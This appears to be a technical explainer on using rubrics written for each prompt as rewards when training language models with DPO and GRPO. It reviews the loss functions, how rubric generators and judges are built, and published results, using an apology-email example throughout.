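# Rubrics written for each prompt as rewards for training language models with DPO and GRPO

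## What the method is and the two ways of training with it

Developers can use per-prompt rubrics to improve a language model on tasks that have no answer key. For each prompt, one model writes a rubric, which is a short list of criteria. A judge model checks answers against the rubric, and its verdicts supply the reward. Developers use these verdicts in two main ways, and the same rubric can serve both. They can pick a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and train on the pair with direct preference optimisation (DPO), or they can score a group of fresh answers and train on the scores with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning.

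Take a request that a shop might send to a language model:

> Write an email apologising to a customer for a late order. Keep it under 100 words, offer a 10% discount, and do not blame the courier.

A program can count the words in the reply and search for "10%", but it can't mark the reply right or wrong, because it can't reliably tell whether "our delivery partner has had a difficult week" blames the courier, or whether the apology reads like one. Mathematics and code are easier to mark, because a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run tests. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a special case of rubric training, in which the rubric has a single criterion that a program can check.

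For the email, the usual substitute is one overall score. It can come from a reward model, a network trained on many human comparisons to give each answer a number, or from a general-purpose language model prompted for a mark out of ten. A draft that runs to 130 words and one that omits the discount might both get a 7, so the model in training would get the same signal for either mistake. The score also reflects whatever else the scorer favours. Gunjal and colleagues point out that reward models tend to rely on length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases, and that they need large volumes of comparisons. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) argues that this kind of reinforcement learning relies on grading being easier than writing, and that a prompted judge loses some of that advantage when it must also work out which qualities matter. A fixed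 list of qualities such as helpfulness and honesty doesn't solve this, because it wouldn't include requirements specific to the email, such as offering a 10% discount.

A rubric splits the judgement into separate criteria. For the email, these might be that it apologises for the delay, stays under 100 words, offers the 10% discount, and avoids blaming the courier even by implication. The judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and the training program combines the verdicts, often with weights. A 130-word draft now loses credit for its length, and a developer reading the log can see why. According to *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a model that searches for sources and writes long research answers, concrete criteria also leave less room for the judge's own biases and make scores more consistent from run to run. Tests by Gunjal and colleagues give some support for using rubrics, since judges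 of every size were better at picking the preferred of two medical answers when they had the rubric.

Single scores can still be useful. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, a strong reward model beat the checklists by a wide margin on one of the five benchmarks. A rubric also rewards only what its criteria cover, so if none of them covers tone, a curt email that meets every criterion gets full marks.

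In reinforcement learning terms, the policy is the language model being trained. Its parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A rollout is one answer sampled from the policy during training. The judge is the model that checks an answer against the rubric, sometimes with help from programs. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase. A preference pair is a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt.

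One model can fill several of these roles. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model both to write the criteria and to judge the answers, and its policies were 7-billion-parameter models from the same family. Gunjal and colleagues, by contrast, used GPT-4o and o3-mini to write rubrics and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to judge.

### DPO: learning from an ordering

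DPO comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They began with the standard goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is to raise the reward without moving far from a starting model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

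Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and sampled answers. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution of answers is from the reference's, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

The older approach was to fit a reward model first and then run reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov and colleagues avoided both steps by using the fact that this problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference probabilities and multiplies each by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, then rescales so that they sum to one. Solving that relation for the reward gives

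$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so it is very expensive to estimate, but it depends only on the prompt. That turns out to be enough. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, takes the probability that one answer beats another to be a function of the difference between their rewards. Both answers share the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains depends on the policy only through one quantity for each answer, the log-ratio

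$$h_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

which is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference and negative if less. The DPO loss, which training makes as small as it can, compares the log-ratios of the two answers in a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

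The average is over $\mathcal{D}$, the set of preference pairs, each with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Before the first update the policy equals the reference, so both ratios are 1 and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the good email by 2 and lowers that of the one blaming the courier by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss falls to about 0.47. The further the policy is from ranking a pair correctly, the more weight that pair gets in the update. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

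DPO uses the judge's rubric totals only to decide which email is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$. The loss doesn't include the totals themselves, so it treats a pair scored 0.90 and 0.85 the same way as a pair scored 0.90 and 0.20. This is useful when the judge is better at ranking than at scoring, but it discards information when the sizes of the gaps are meaningful.

The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the good email becomes less likely, as long as the bad email's probability falls by a larger factor. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note more generally in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that a lower DPO loss has no theoretical guarantee of a higher expected reward.

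### GRPO: learning from scores within a group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for training on mathematics problems, as a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that uses fewer computing resources. Both algorithms reinforce answers whose reward is above a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward. PPO gets the baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the policy, that has to be trained alongside it. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

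For a prompt $x$, the training program samples $G$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and computes an advantage for each answer:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $\mathrm{std}$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If four emails score 1.0, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first email more likely and the last one less likely. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an email gets that email's advantage, so a clumsy sentence in the best email gets as much credit as the sentence offering the discount.

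The objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]\Big\}\right]$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\, y_{i,<t})}$$

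The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over prompts and sampled groups. $|y_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, $y_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token, and $y_{i,<t}$ is the tokens before that one. $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$ is the version of the policy that generated the group of answers, and the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ measures how much more or less likely the token has become since then. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that the developer picks. The objective stops rewarding increases in the probability of a token in a good answer once the ratio rises above $1+\varepsilon$, and decreases for a token in a bad answer once it falls below $1-\varepsilon$. This keeps one batch of answers from changing the policy too much. The last term pulls the policy towards the reference with strength $\beta$, as in DPO.

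*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and updated the policy once per batch. With a single update, the policy is still identical to its "old" version when the gradient is computed, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Clipping starts to matter when a developer reuses a batch for several updates. The formula also varies between papers. Lanchantin and colleagues leave out the division by answer length, because earlier work had shown that it can bias the optimisation, and they define the advantage without dividing by the standard deviation.

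GRPO needs more from the rubric than DPO does. The rewards must be comparable within the group, so all $G$ emails must be scored with the same rubric on the same scale. They don't have to be comparable between prompts, because adding a constant to every reward in the group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves $\hat{A}_i$ unchanged. But the spacing between scores within the group also matters, so a judge that ranks the emails correctly but spaces their scores badly will still distort the training.

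The scores must also differ for GRPO to learn from them. If all four emails get 0.75, every advantage is zero and the reward term contributes no gradient. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) makes it a design rule that rewards should differ whenever answers differ in quality, and that the final reward should preserve partial credit rather than reduce it to pass or fail. DPO has a milder version of the problem, because two tied answers can't be ranked and so can't form a preference pair.

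### When the answers date from, and which model wrote them

Offline training uses answers collected before training begins, and online training samples new answers from the current policy as it learns. This difference in timing is separate from which model wrote the answers, since offline answers can come from either the policy or a different model. People often confuse the two when they describe DPO as the offline method and GRPO as the online one, and then take "offline" to mean that the answers came from another model.

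A developer who samples two apology emails per prompt from the policy on Monday, has the judge rank them overnight, and runs DPO on Tuesday is training offline on the policy's own answers. The original DPO recipe from Rafailov and colleagues does this by sampling both answers from the reference policy, and *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* also trains offline on the policy's own answers in its experiments. A developer who downloads a public preference dataset, or collects emails from a larger model, is training offline on someone else's answers. DPO permits this because its loss does not depend on where the pair came from, which Lanchantin and colleagues count among its advantages. In GRPO, the denominator of $\rho_{i,t}$ is a probability under the policy that wrote the answers, and the standard practice is to sample every group from the current policy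 or a very recent copy.

DPO can run online too. Lanchantin and colleagues vary the number $s$ of parameter updates between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. Offline DPO has $s = \infty$, fully online DPO has $s = 1$, and they also tested values of 5, 10 and 100. Iterative DPO, in which the developer trains on a whole dataset and then samples new answers from the updated policy for the next round, is closer to offline DPO.

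Papers use "online" and "offline" inconsistently. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the field has no agreed definition of the terms, and that some researchers call even RLHF offline if its reward model stays fixed. *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (2024) reserves "offline" for a dataset collected in advance, and uses "on-policy" for data from the current policy and "off-policy" for data from a different one. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) calls the dichotomy often inaccurate in practice, because an offline algorithm whose data is steadily refreshed is in effect online. That seems right, and it is a reason to check how old the answers behind any "offline" result were and who wrote them.

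Both properties affect what the policy can learn. Answers sampled from the policy before training resemble what it writes at first, but less so as training continues. After a thousand updates, it may no longer blame the courier, and it can then learn little from pairs built around that mistake. *DeepSeekMath* reports a small demonstration on mathematics, in which one model was fine-tuned on correct answers sampled from the initial model and another on correct answers sampled from the current one. The two did about equally well early on, but the second did clearly better later. Answers from another model may be a poor match from the first step, since the policy might hardly ever write either email in a pair.

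Training on fresh answers is also limited by what the model tends to write, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) observes of online preference methods. If the policy almost never writes an email that leaves out the courier, sampling more answers won't help much.

A developer choosing between DPO and GRPO with the same rubric faces three trade-offs. Fresher data shows the policy's current mistakes but requires generating and judging answers throughout training. The baseline an email must beat to count as good is a single rejected answer in DPO and the average of its group in GRPO. The reward definition determines how much of the judge's detail is kept, from a full weighted score to only which of two emails is better.

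### Where the method came from

RLHF gave developers a way to train on comparisons between answers, but the standards behind those comparisons were left unwritten. Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues published in 2022, replaced them with a fixed set of written principles that a model applies when it gives feedback on answers. Rubrics go further by fitting the criteria to each prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe this step in Bayesian terms. A constitution is like a prior over criteria, set before anyone has seen a prompt, and a rubric is what the prior becomes once the prompt is known. They mean this as an analogy and don't suggest that every system literally performs Bayesian updating.

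Criteria for individual prompts were widely used in testing before they were widely used in training. The best-known example is HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of medical conversations. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the benchmark's 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. Few developers could pay for that across a training set, so the criteria for training had to come from models. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, published in April 2025, took a step in that direction with a judge called DeepSeek-GRM. The prompt instructs the judge to state weighted criteria specific to the query before it gives any scores. The judge writes these criteria as part of each judgement, so there is no separate rubric to reuse for later answers.

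Two papers in July 2025 used rubrics written for each prompt to train language models. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* presented reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), which despite its name trains with DPO. It used model-written checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations and improved a 7-billion-parameter model on all five benchmarks tested. Gunjal and colleagues, who later presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, used rubrics as rewards for GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. Their method outperformed training on a judge's direct scores. Both teams trained models from the Qwen2.5-7B family, but they used different tasks, judges and benchmarks, so their results don't show whether DPO or GRPO works better.

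Model developers have since reported using rubrics in their own training. *DR Tulu* was trained with weighted criteria specific to each question, and the judge scored each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. DeepSeek used GRPO to train specialist models for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that are hard to verify, it replaced conventional reward models with rubric-guided data and used the policy itself as the judge. Its description doesn't make clear whether each prompt had its own rubric.

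## Writing a rubric for each prompt

Neither DPO nor GRPO can make up for what the rubric leaves out. A model called the rubric generator usually writes one rubric per prompt, and the developer reuses it for every answer to that prompt. Researchers disagree most about what input to give the generator. The input can be the prompt alone, or the prompt with a reference answer, a few ordinary answers, or a pair of answers with the better one labeled.

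### What makes a criterion usable

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* requires every checklist item to be a yes/no question about a particular answer, and counts the answer as acceptable exactly when every reply is yes. This works only if the checklist covers most of what matters and demands nothing that the prompt doesn't imply. The paper also calls for objective, atomic items (each testing one thing), which are easier to check. Mistakenly giving an answer credit during checking tends to damage reinforcement learning more than mistakenly withholding it.

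Gunjal and colleagues add that a criterion should be self-contained, so that a judge can apply it without outside context or specialist knowledge. One of their medical prompts is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. Its rubric specifies a recommendation of about 150 mEq over the first four hours, which any careful reader can check. A criterion such as "Recommends a safe dose" would require the judge to know what dose is safe.

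A criterion can be atomic and easy to check and still not belong in the rubric. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents an evaluator called ReVeR, whose generator is instructed to test each criterion before keeping it. The criterion must follow from the prompt or the type of task, and it must capture a condition of success or failure. Good answers that differ in substance must all be able to meet it. It must also stay useful for answers not yet written and not repeat another criterion. "Mentions that the parcel is now on its way" would fail for the apology email because a good apology could leave that out.

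Many systems also follow *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) in sorting criteria into hard rules and principles. A hard rule is an explicit requirement that an answer meets or fails, and a principle is a quality that it has to some degree. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs, and the rubric lists the paragraph limit as a hard rule and "Employ sensory-rich language" as a principle. Two judges without rubrics preferred the answer that broke the limit, but the judge with the rubric didn't. Criteria don't always fit the two types cleanly. The same rubric lists "Use strong imagery and creative language" as a hard rule because the prompt asks for it, although imagery is a matter of degree.

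### What the generator can work from

The simplest method is to give a language model the prompt and ask for criteria. This needs no other data, but the model may just turn the prompt's sentences into questions. For the apology email, it would probably produce criteria for the word limit, the discount and the ban on blaming the courier, but might not mention tone.

*Several answers of varying quality.* To produce checklists that do more than restate the prompt, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* defines a requirement as anything whose absence makes an answer fail. Four Qwen2.5 models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, first answer the prompt. A 72-billion-parameter model then reads their answers, writes a checklist of all the ways they could fail, and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these candidate-based checklists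 with direct ones, which the same large model wrote from the prompt alone. Grading 50 prompts by hand, they preferred the candidate-based list 56% of the time and the direct list 38%. The biggest difference was in atomicity (whether each item tests a single thing), where the candidate-based lists scored 90% and the direct lists 68%. In a blind comparison on 500 prompts, GPT-4o also preferred the candidate-based lists overall, but it rated them slightly less comprehensive than the direct ones, while the researchers had rated them more comprehensive.

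Candidate-based checklists also gave better training results on two of three benchmarks. The researchers ran their DPO recipe once with each kind of checklist and tested the models on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. They report an average of 76.9 with direct checklists and 78.6 with candidate-based ones. The four scores behind the first figure average 75.8, so the gap may be larger than reported. Both 76.9 and 75.8 are below the model's score of 77.3 before training. On FollowBench, which tests prompts with increasing numbers of constraints, the share of answers meeting every constraint was 72.8% with direct checklists and 75.3% with candidate-based ones. The two kinds did equally well on InFoBench. The researchers warn that their IFEval scores varied somewhat from model to model, so these results are moderate evidence that showing the generator some answers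 helps.

Even with these checklists, the trained model in early experiments sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers fixed this by adding the same criterion to every checklist, at full weight. It requires the answer to address the request directly, leave out off-topic material, and use a tone that suits the context.

Gunjal and colleagues give the model that writes the rubric a reference answer from an expert or a stronger model. It turns the answer into a list of criteria, 7.5 per prompt on average, and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake to avoid). To test the value of the reference answer, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written criteria, and tested it on 1,000 others.

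| What supplied the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall mark, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall mark, comparing with the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

Training with a rubric written without a reference answer raised scores by about eight points over training with a mark alone, and adding the reference raised them by about four more. The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote with references. This is surprising because physicians also wrote the test's criteria, and it suggests that a developer with good reference answers may not need experts to write rubrics.

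Which model wrote the rubrics mattered less than whether it had reference answers. Without them, rubrics from GPT-4o led to the best score, 34.2%, below the 35.9% from the smaller o3-mini with references. Rubrics from larger models didn't always lead to higher scores either. Those from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to 31.9%, and those from a 32-billion-parameter one led to 31.1%.

Another experiment in the paper removed parts of the rubric. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, so the less important criteria contributed something. Removing the pitfalls made no difference. Surprisingly, removing the category labels, which show the judge how important each criterion is, raised the score to 38.8%. This result doesn't support the idea that labels help, but it isn't strong evidence against weights either, because a gap of 1.6 points could easily be noise.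 Rubrics that o3-mini wrote with reference answers score 35.9% in one of the paper's comparisons and 37.2% in this one.

Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls were too vague to be useful, because a model can't easily predict which mistakes another model will make. The wording may also be part of the problem. Pitfalls are supposed to describe the good behaviour, as in "avoids misinformation", so that an answer earns credit for meeting them. But one in the bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention the risks", which describes the mistake. A program that gave it positive weight would reward answers for leaving out the risks.

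The reference also limits the rubric. An answer that recommends a different dose of bicarbonate fails an essential criterion, even if a doctor could defend that dose. Some references contain very little. The reference for a chemistry prompt about boric acid is one sentence stating that the acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric has seven criteria, so most of them must have come from the generator rather than the reference.

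*A preferred and a rejected answer.* Public datasets contain many pairs of answers with a label for the better one, and Liu and colleagues use these to write rubrics. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model receives the prompt, both answers and the label, and writes hard rules and principles that explain the preference.
2. The same model judges the pair using the new rubric. If its verdict disagrees with the label, the researchers discard the rubric.
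3. They fine-tune a smaller model to write the surviving rubrics from the prompt alone, since new prompts come without a labelled pair.

The smaller generator and a judge trained on the same data form an evaluator called Rubric-RM. On ten sets of preference pairs, it picked the preferred answer 70.1% of the time on average. The same 8-billion-parameter model, prompted to write rubrics and judge with them but without this training, averaged 57.7%. Liu and colleagues credit the rubrics, but they also trained the judge, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rubrics. The filter in the second step also lets through useless rubrics when the model would have picked the right answer without them.

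*Several evaluator roles.* Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) worry in *Many Voices, One Reward* that a single rubric generator may overlook whole dimensions of quality, whatever information it is given. One of their prompts asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ, which is impossible in one reply. An ordinary rubric rewards listing all the companies and describing each one. An answer that covers Apple and Amazon and sounds thorough can score well on it.

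The method prompts one model five times, as a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. In each role, the model receives the prompt and one sample answer, and writes three to seven yes/no criteria weighted from 1 to 3. A program then pools the lists and deletes exact duplicates. For the NASDAQ prompt, the pooled rubric includes criteria for whether the answer acknowledges that full coverage is impractical and offers a method instead.

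Five calls produce more criteria than one, so the extra length alone might explain any gain. To test this, Fu and colleagues ran an ordinary generator five times and pooled the results in the same way. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the five roles reached 51.2% on RewardBench 2, where a judge must typically score a correct answer above three wrong ones, while the repeated generator reached 43.9%. On JudgeBench, another test of judges, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. No single role came close to all five together, so the variety of roles does seem to matter. As GRPO rewards, the five-role rubrics beat the best single-generator rubrics by 1.7 points on one benchmark and 3.4 on another.

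Five roles can produce a rubric of up to 35 criteria, which is a drawback because the judge must check each one for every answer. Near-duplicates are also kept. For example, the NASDAQ rubric has two criteria, both at the highest weight, that reward admitting the request is too broad. Fu and colleagues see such agreement between roles as a sign that a criterion is important, whereas ReVeR's tests would remove the repetition.

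### Training the generator and the judge

Rubric-RM learns by imitation, so nothing in its training tests whether a new rubric helps the judge. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, add that test. Their evaluator, Rubric-ARM, starts from the same kind of imitation and then trains both parts with GRPO on labelled pairs. (Here GRPO is training the evaluator. The policy comes later.)

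The generator and the judge take turns training. First the generator stays fixed and the judge learns. The judge earns its reward mainly by picking the preferred answer, and partly by addressing every criterion before deciding. Then the judge stays fixed and the generator learns. A rubric earns a reward of 1 if the judge picks the preferred answer when using it, and 0 otherwise. If both changed at once, neither would have a stable target. For example, a rubric that worked well with one version of the judge might fail with the next.

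Xu and colleagues train the judge first because its learning signal is less noisy. During the judge's turn, each pair keeps one stored rubric, so only the judge's verdicts vary. During the generator's turn, the rubrics vary too, and the judge's mistakes add more noise. They prove that the generator's updates have higher variance, under an assumption about the relative size of the two models' gradients. In their experiment, average accuracy was 74.8% when the judge was trained first and 72.4% when the generator was. About 70% of that drop comes from one of the ten test sets, which contains precise instructions and where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. Removing the reward for form caused a similar drop on the same set. The order probably matters, but the average makes the effect look more general than it is.

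Rubric-ARM's judge compares two answers and can't score one by itself, which is awkward for GRPO. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, adapt the alternating scheme to a judge that gives each answer its own score. The difficulty is that a preference label gives the order of two answers but not the score that either deserves. Their solution is to have the judge score each answer $n$ times and compare every score with the other answer's average:

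$$R^{+}_{m} = \mathbb{1}\big[s^{+}_{m} > \bar{s}^{-}\big], \qquad R^{-}_{m} = \mathbb{1}\big[s^{-}_{m} < \bar{s}^{+}\big]$$

Here $s^{+}_{m}$ and $s^{-}_{m}$ are the $m$-th scores for the preferred and rejected answers, and $\bar{s}^{+}$ and $\bar{s}^{-}$ are the averages. $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge scores the better of two emails 0.9 and 0.5, and the worse one 0.8 and 0.4. The averages are 0.7 and 0.6. The judge earns a reward for the 0.9, because it is above 0.6, and for the 0.4, because it is below 0.7. It earns nothing for the 0.5 and the 0.8. Over many pairs, the judge learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer that people prefer, without seeing both answers together.

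The generator receives a reward of 1 when the fixed judge scores the preferred answer higher under its rubric, minus a penalty if the rubric is long or repetitive. The full system averaged 73.1% on the same ten test sets, against 72.3% without the penalty and 69.3% before any reinforcement learning. The full system's average is 1.7 points below Rubric-ARM's, which seems a small loss given that GRPO can use its scores directly. The method still relies on a stronger model, because the initial imitation stage uses verdicts from GPT-5-mini.

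All three of these systems begin by training a smaller model to imitate rubrics that another model wrote with both answers and the label in its input. Liu and Wang object that the smaller model has only the prompt, so it learns to reproduce conclusions without the information behind them. In ReVeR, the larger "teacher" model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) works under the same restrictions as its students. It reasons about the task and writes a rubric from the prompt alone, then judges the two answers in separate runs. A program uses the label only at the end, to keep the examples in which the preferred answer scored higher. Liu and Wang kept 30,310 of 41,388 pairs this way and used them to train a rubric generator and a judge, each with 4 billion parameters.

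They call this label-blind distillation because neither the label nor the competing answer can affect what the teacher writes. The pairs still have some influence on which rubrics are kept, since even a sound rubric is discarded if it gives both answers the same score. Ties made up about a fifth of the rejected examples.

### The dispute over seeing answers first

Writing a rubric from answers is useful because they contain mistakes that are hard to predict from the prompt, and criteria based on those mistakes will distinguish between answers. Training needs such criteria because a criterion that every answer in a GRPO group meets has no effect on the advantages.

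Fu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that seeing a sample answer helps a model write a rubric. They ran their ordinary single generator with and without one sample answer, using five models and three benchmarks. The sample improved accuracy in all fifteen cases. On RewardBench 2, accuracy rose from 29.4% to 40.3% for the smallest model and from 52.3% to 64.4% for the largest.

Liu and Wang, who had both worked on OpenRubrics, object that such rubrics fit the answers the generator happened to read, and may miss requirements that all of those answers meet or all of them fail. Suppose two draft emails both offer the discount and run to 130 words, but only one blames the courier. A generator looking for differences would write a criterion about the courier and might write no others. The rubric then wouldn't penalise the policy if it later stopped offering the discount, or reward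 it for writing an email under 100 words.

The objection applies less to OpenRubrics than this example suggests, because OpenRubrics also instructs its generator to extract explicit requirements from the prompt. The objection is stronger for requirements that the prompt only implies.

To measure the problem, Liu and Wang used RubricBench, a benchmark for which experts wrote rubrics from the prompt alone. A matching model decided which generated criteria meant the same as an expert's. Precision is the share of generated criteria that match, recall is the share of expert criteria that the generator found, and F1 combines the two. These are the results for the 123 instruction-following prompts:

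| Generator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeR after distillation | 48.3 | 47.2 | 46.3 |
| ReVeR after further reinforcement learning | 39.0 | 39.2 | 38.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 31.9 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Rubric-RM | 26.4 | 43.8 | 32.2 |

ReVeR's distilled generator writes the rubrics closest to the experts' own, including on ordinary chat prompts. But the results only partly support the objection. A generator that misses requirements should have low recall, yet ReVeR leads Rubric-RM by only 3.4 points in recall. The gap in precision is larger, so the older generators differ mostly by adding criteria that the experts didn't think necessary. The test also favours ReVeR, because its generator and the experts worked from the same information. An expert who had read some bad answers might have written a different rubric.

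The second row of the table is more troubling. Liu and Wang trained the distilled generator further with GRPO, rewarding it whenever the fixed judge scored the preferred answer higher. Its average accuracy on preference pairs rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but its agreement with the experts fell by 8.2 points. This happened because the reward favours graded principles over hard rules. Two answers often tie on hard rules because both meet them, and a tie gets no reward, while graded principles nearly always separate the two. The share of hard rules in the generator's instruction-following rubrics fell from 66.1% to 52.5%, as it dropped plain requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish and added generic qualities such as accuracy.

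This generator was never given an answer as input, yet it developed much the same fault that Liu and Wang attribute to generators that are given one. Rewarding rubrics only for separating answers seems to be enough to cause this fault. Accuracy on preference pairs, the main measure in most of these papers, therefore can't show whether a rubric is faithful to the task.

A developer can reconcile the two sides by first taking the explicit requirements from the prompt, then showing the generator some answers. The generator can add criteria for the mistakes it finds but can't remove existing ones.

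### What a poor rubric does to a judge

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, found that even a capable judge doesn't ignore a bad rubric. They used pairs of answers in which the worse one had the more attractive style, and had two 8-billion-parameter models write rubrics after reading both answers without being told which was better. Most rubrics barely changed the judge's confidence. They then sampled five rubrics per pair, had GPT-5 rate them, and kept 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric and one poor one. The table gives the judge's accuracy in picking the better answer.

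| Model | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Poor rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B-SFT | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

A poor rubric lowered each judge's score by more than ten points, leaving it below the score with no rubric. The exact size of these differences should be treated with some caution, because GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on how well they separated the chosen answer from the rejected one. A rubric could therefore be rated good partly because it pointed to the right answer, and a developer without labels couldn't select rubrics this way.

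Kawabata and Sugawara train the judge to identify misleading rubrics. For each labelled pair, they sample 16 rubrics and measure how far each one moves the judge towards the right answer, compared with using no rubric. The OpenRubrics filter doesn't make this comparison. They then pair the most helpful rubric with the most misleading one and use DPO on these preference pairs to train the rubric generator. They use GRPO to train the judge to label a rubric helpful or misleading before using it. If the label is "misleading", the system judges again without the rubric.

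The training made the judge much more robust to poor rubrics. As their share rose from 10% to 90%, the accuracy of an ordinary Qwen3-8B judge fell from 73% to 52%, while the new judge's fell only from 76% to 70%. The weaker Tulu model gained less, and when most rubrics were good it did slightly worse than an ordinary judge, apparently because it rejected some useful rubrics. C2 also writes its rubrics for a pair of answers rather than for a prompt, so it suits labelling DPO pairs better than scoring a whole GRPO group.

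### A rubric for the apology email

Most of the rubric for the email can come from the prompt. The weights below follow Gunjal and colleagues, who give essential criteria 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The email is under 100 words long. | 1.0 |
| The email offers the customer a 10% discount. | 1.0 |
| The email takes responsibility for the late order and does not blame the courier, even by implication. | 0.7 |
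| The email has a warm tone. | 0.3 |

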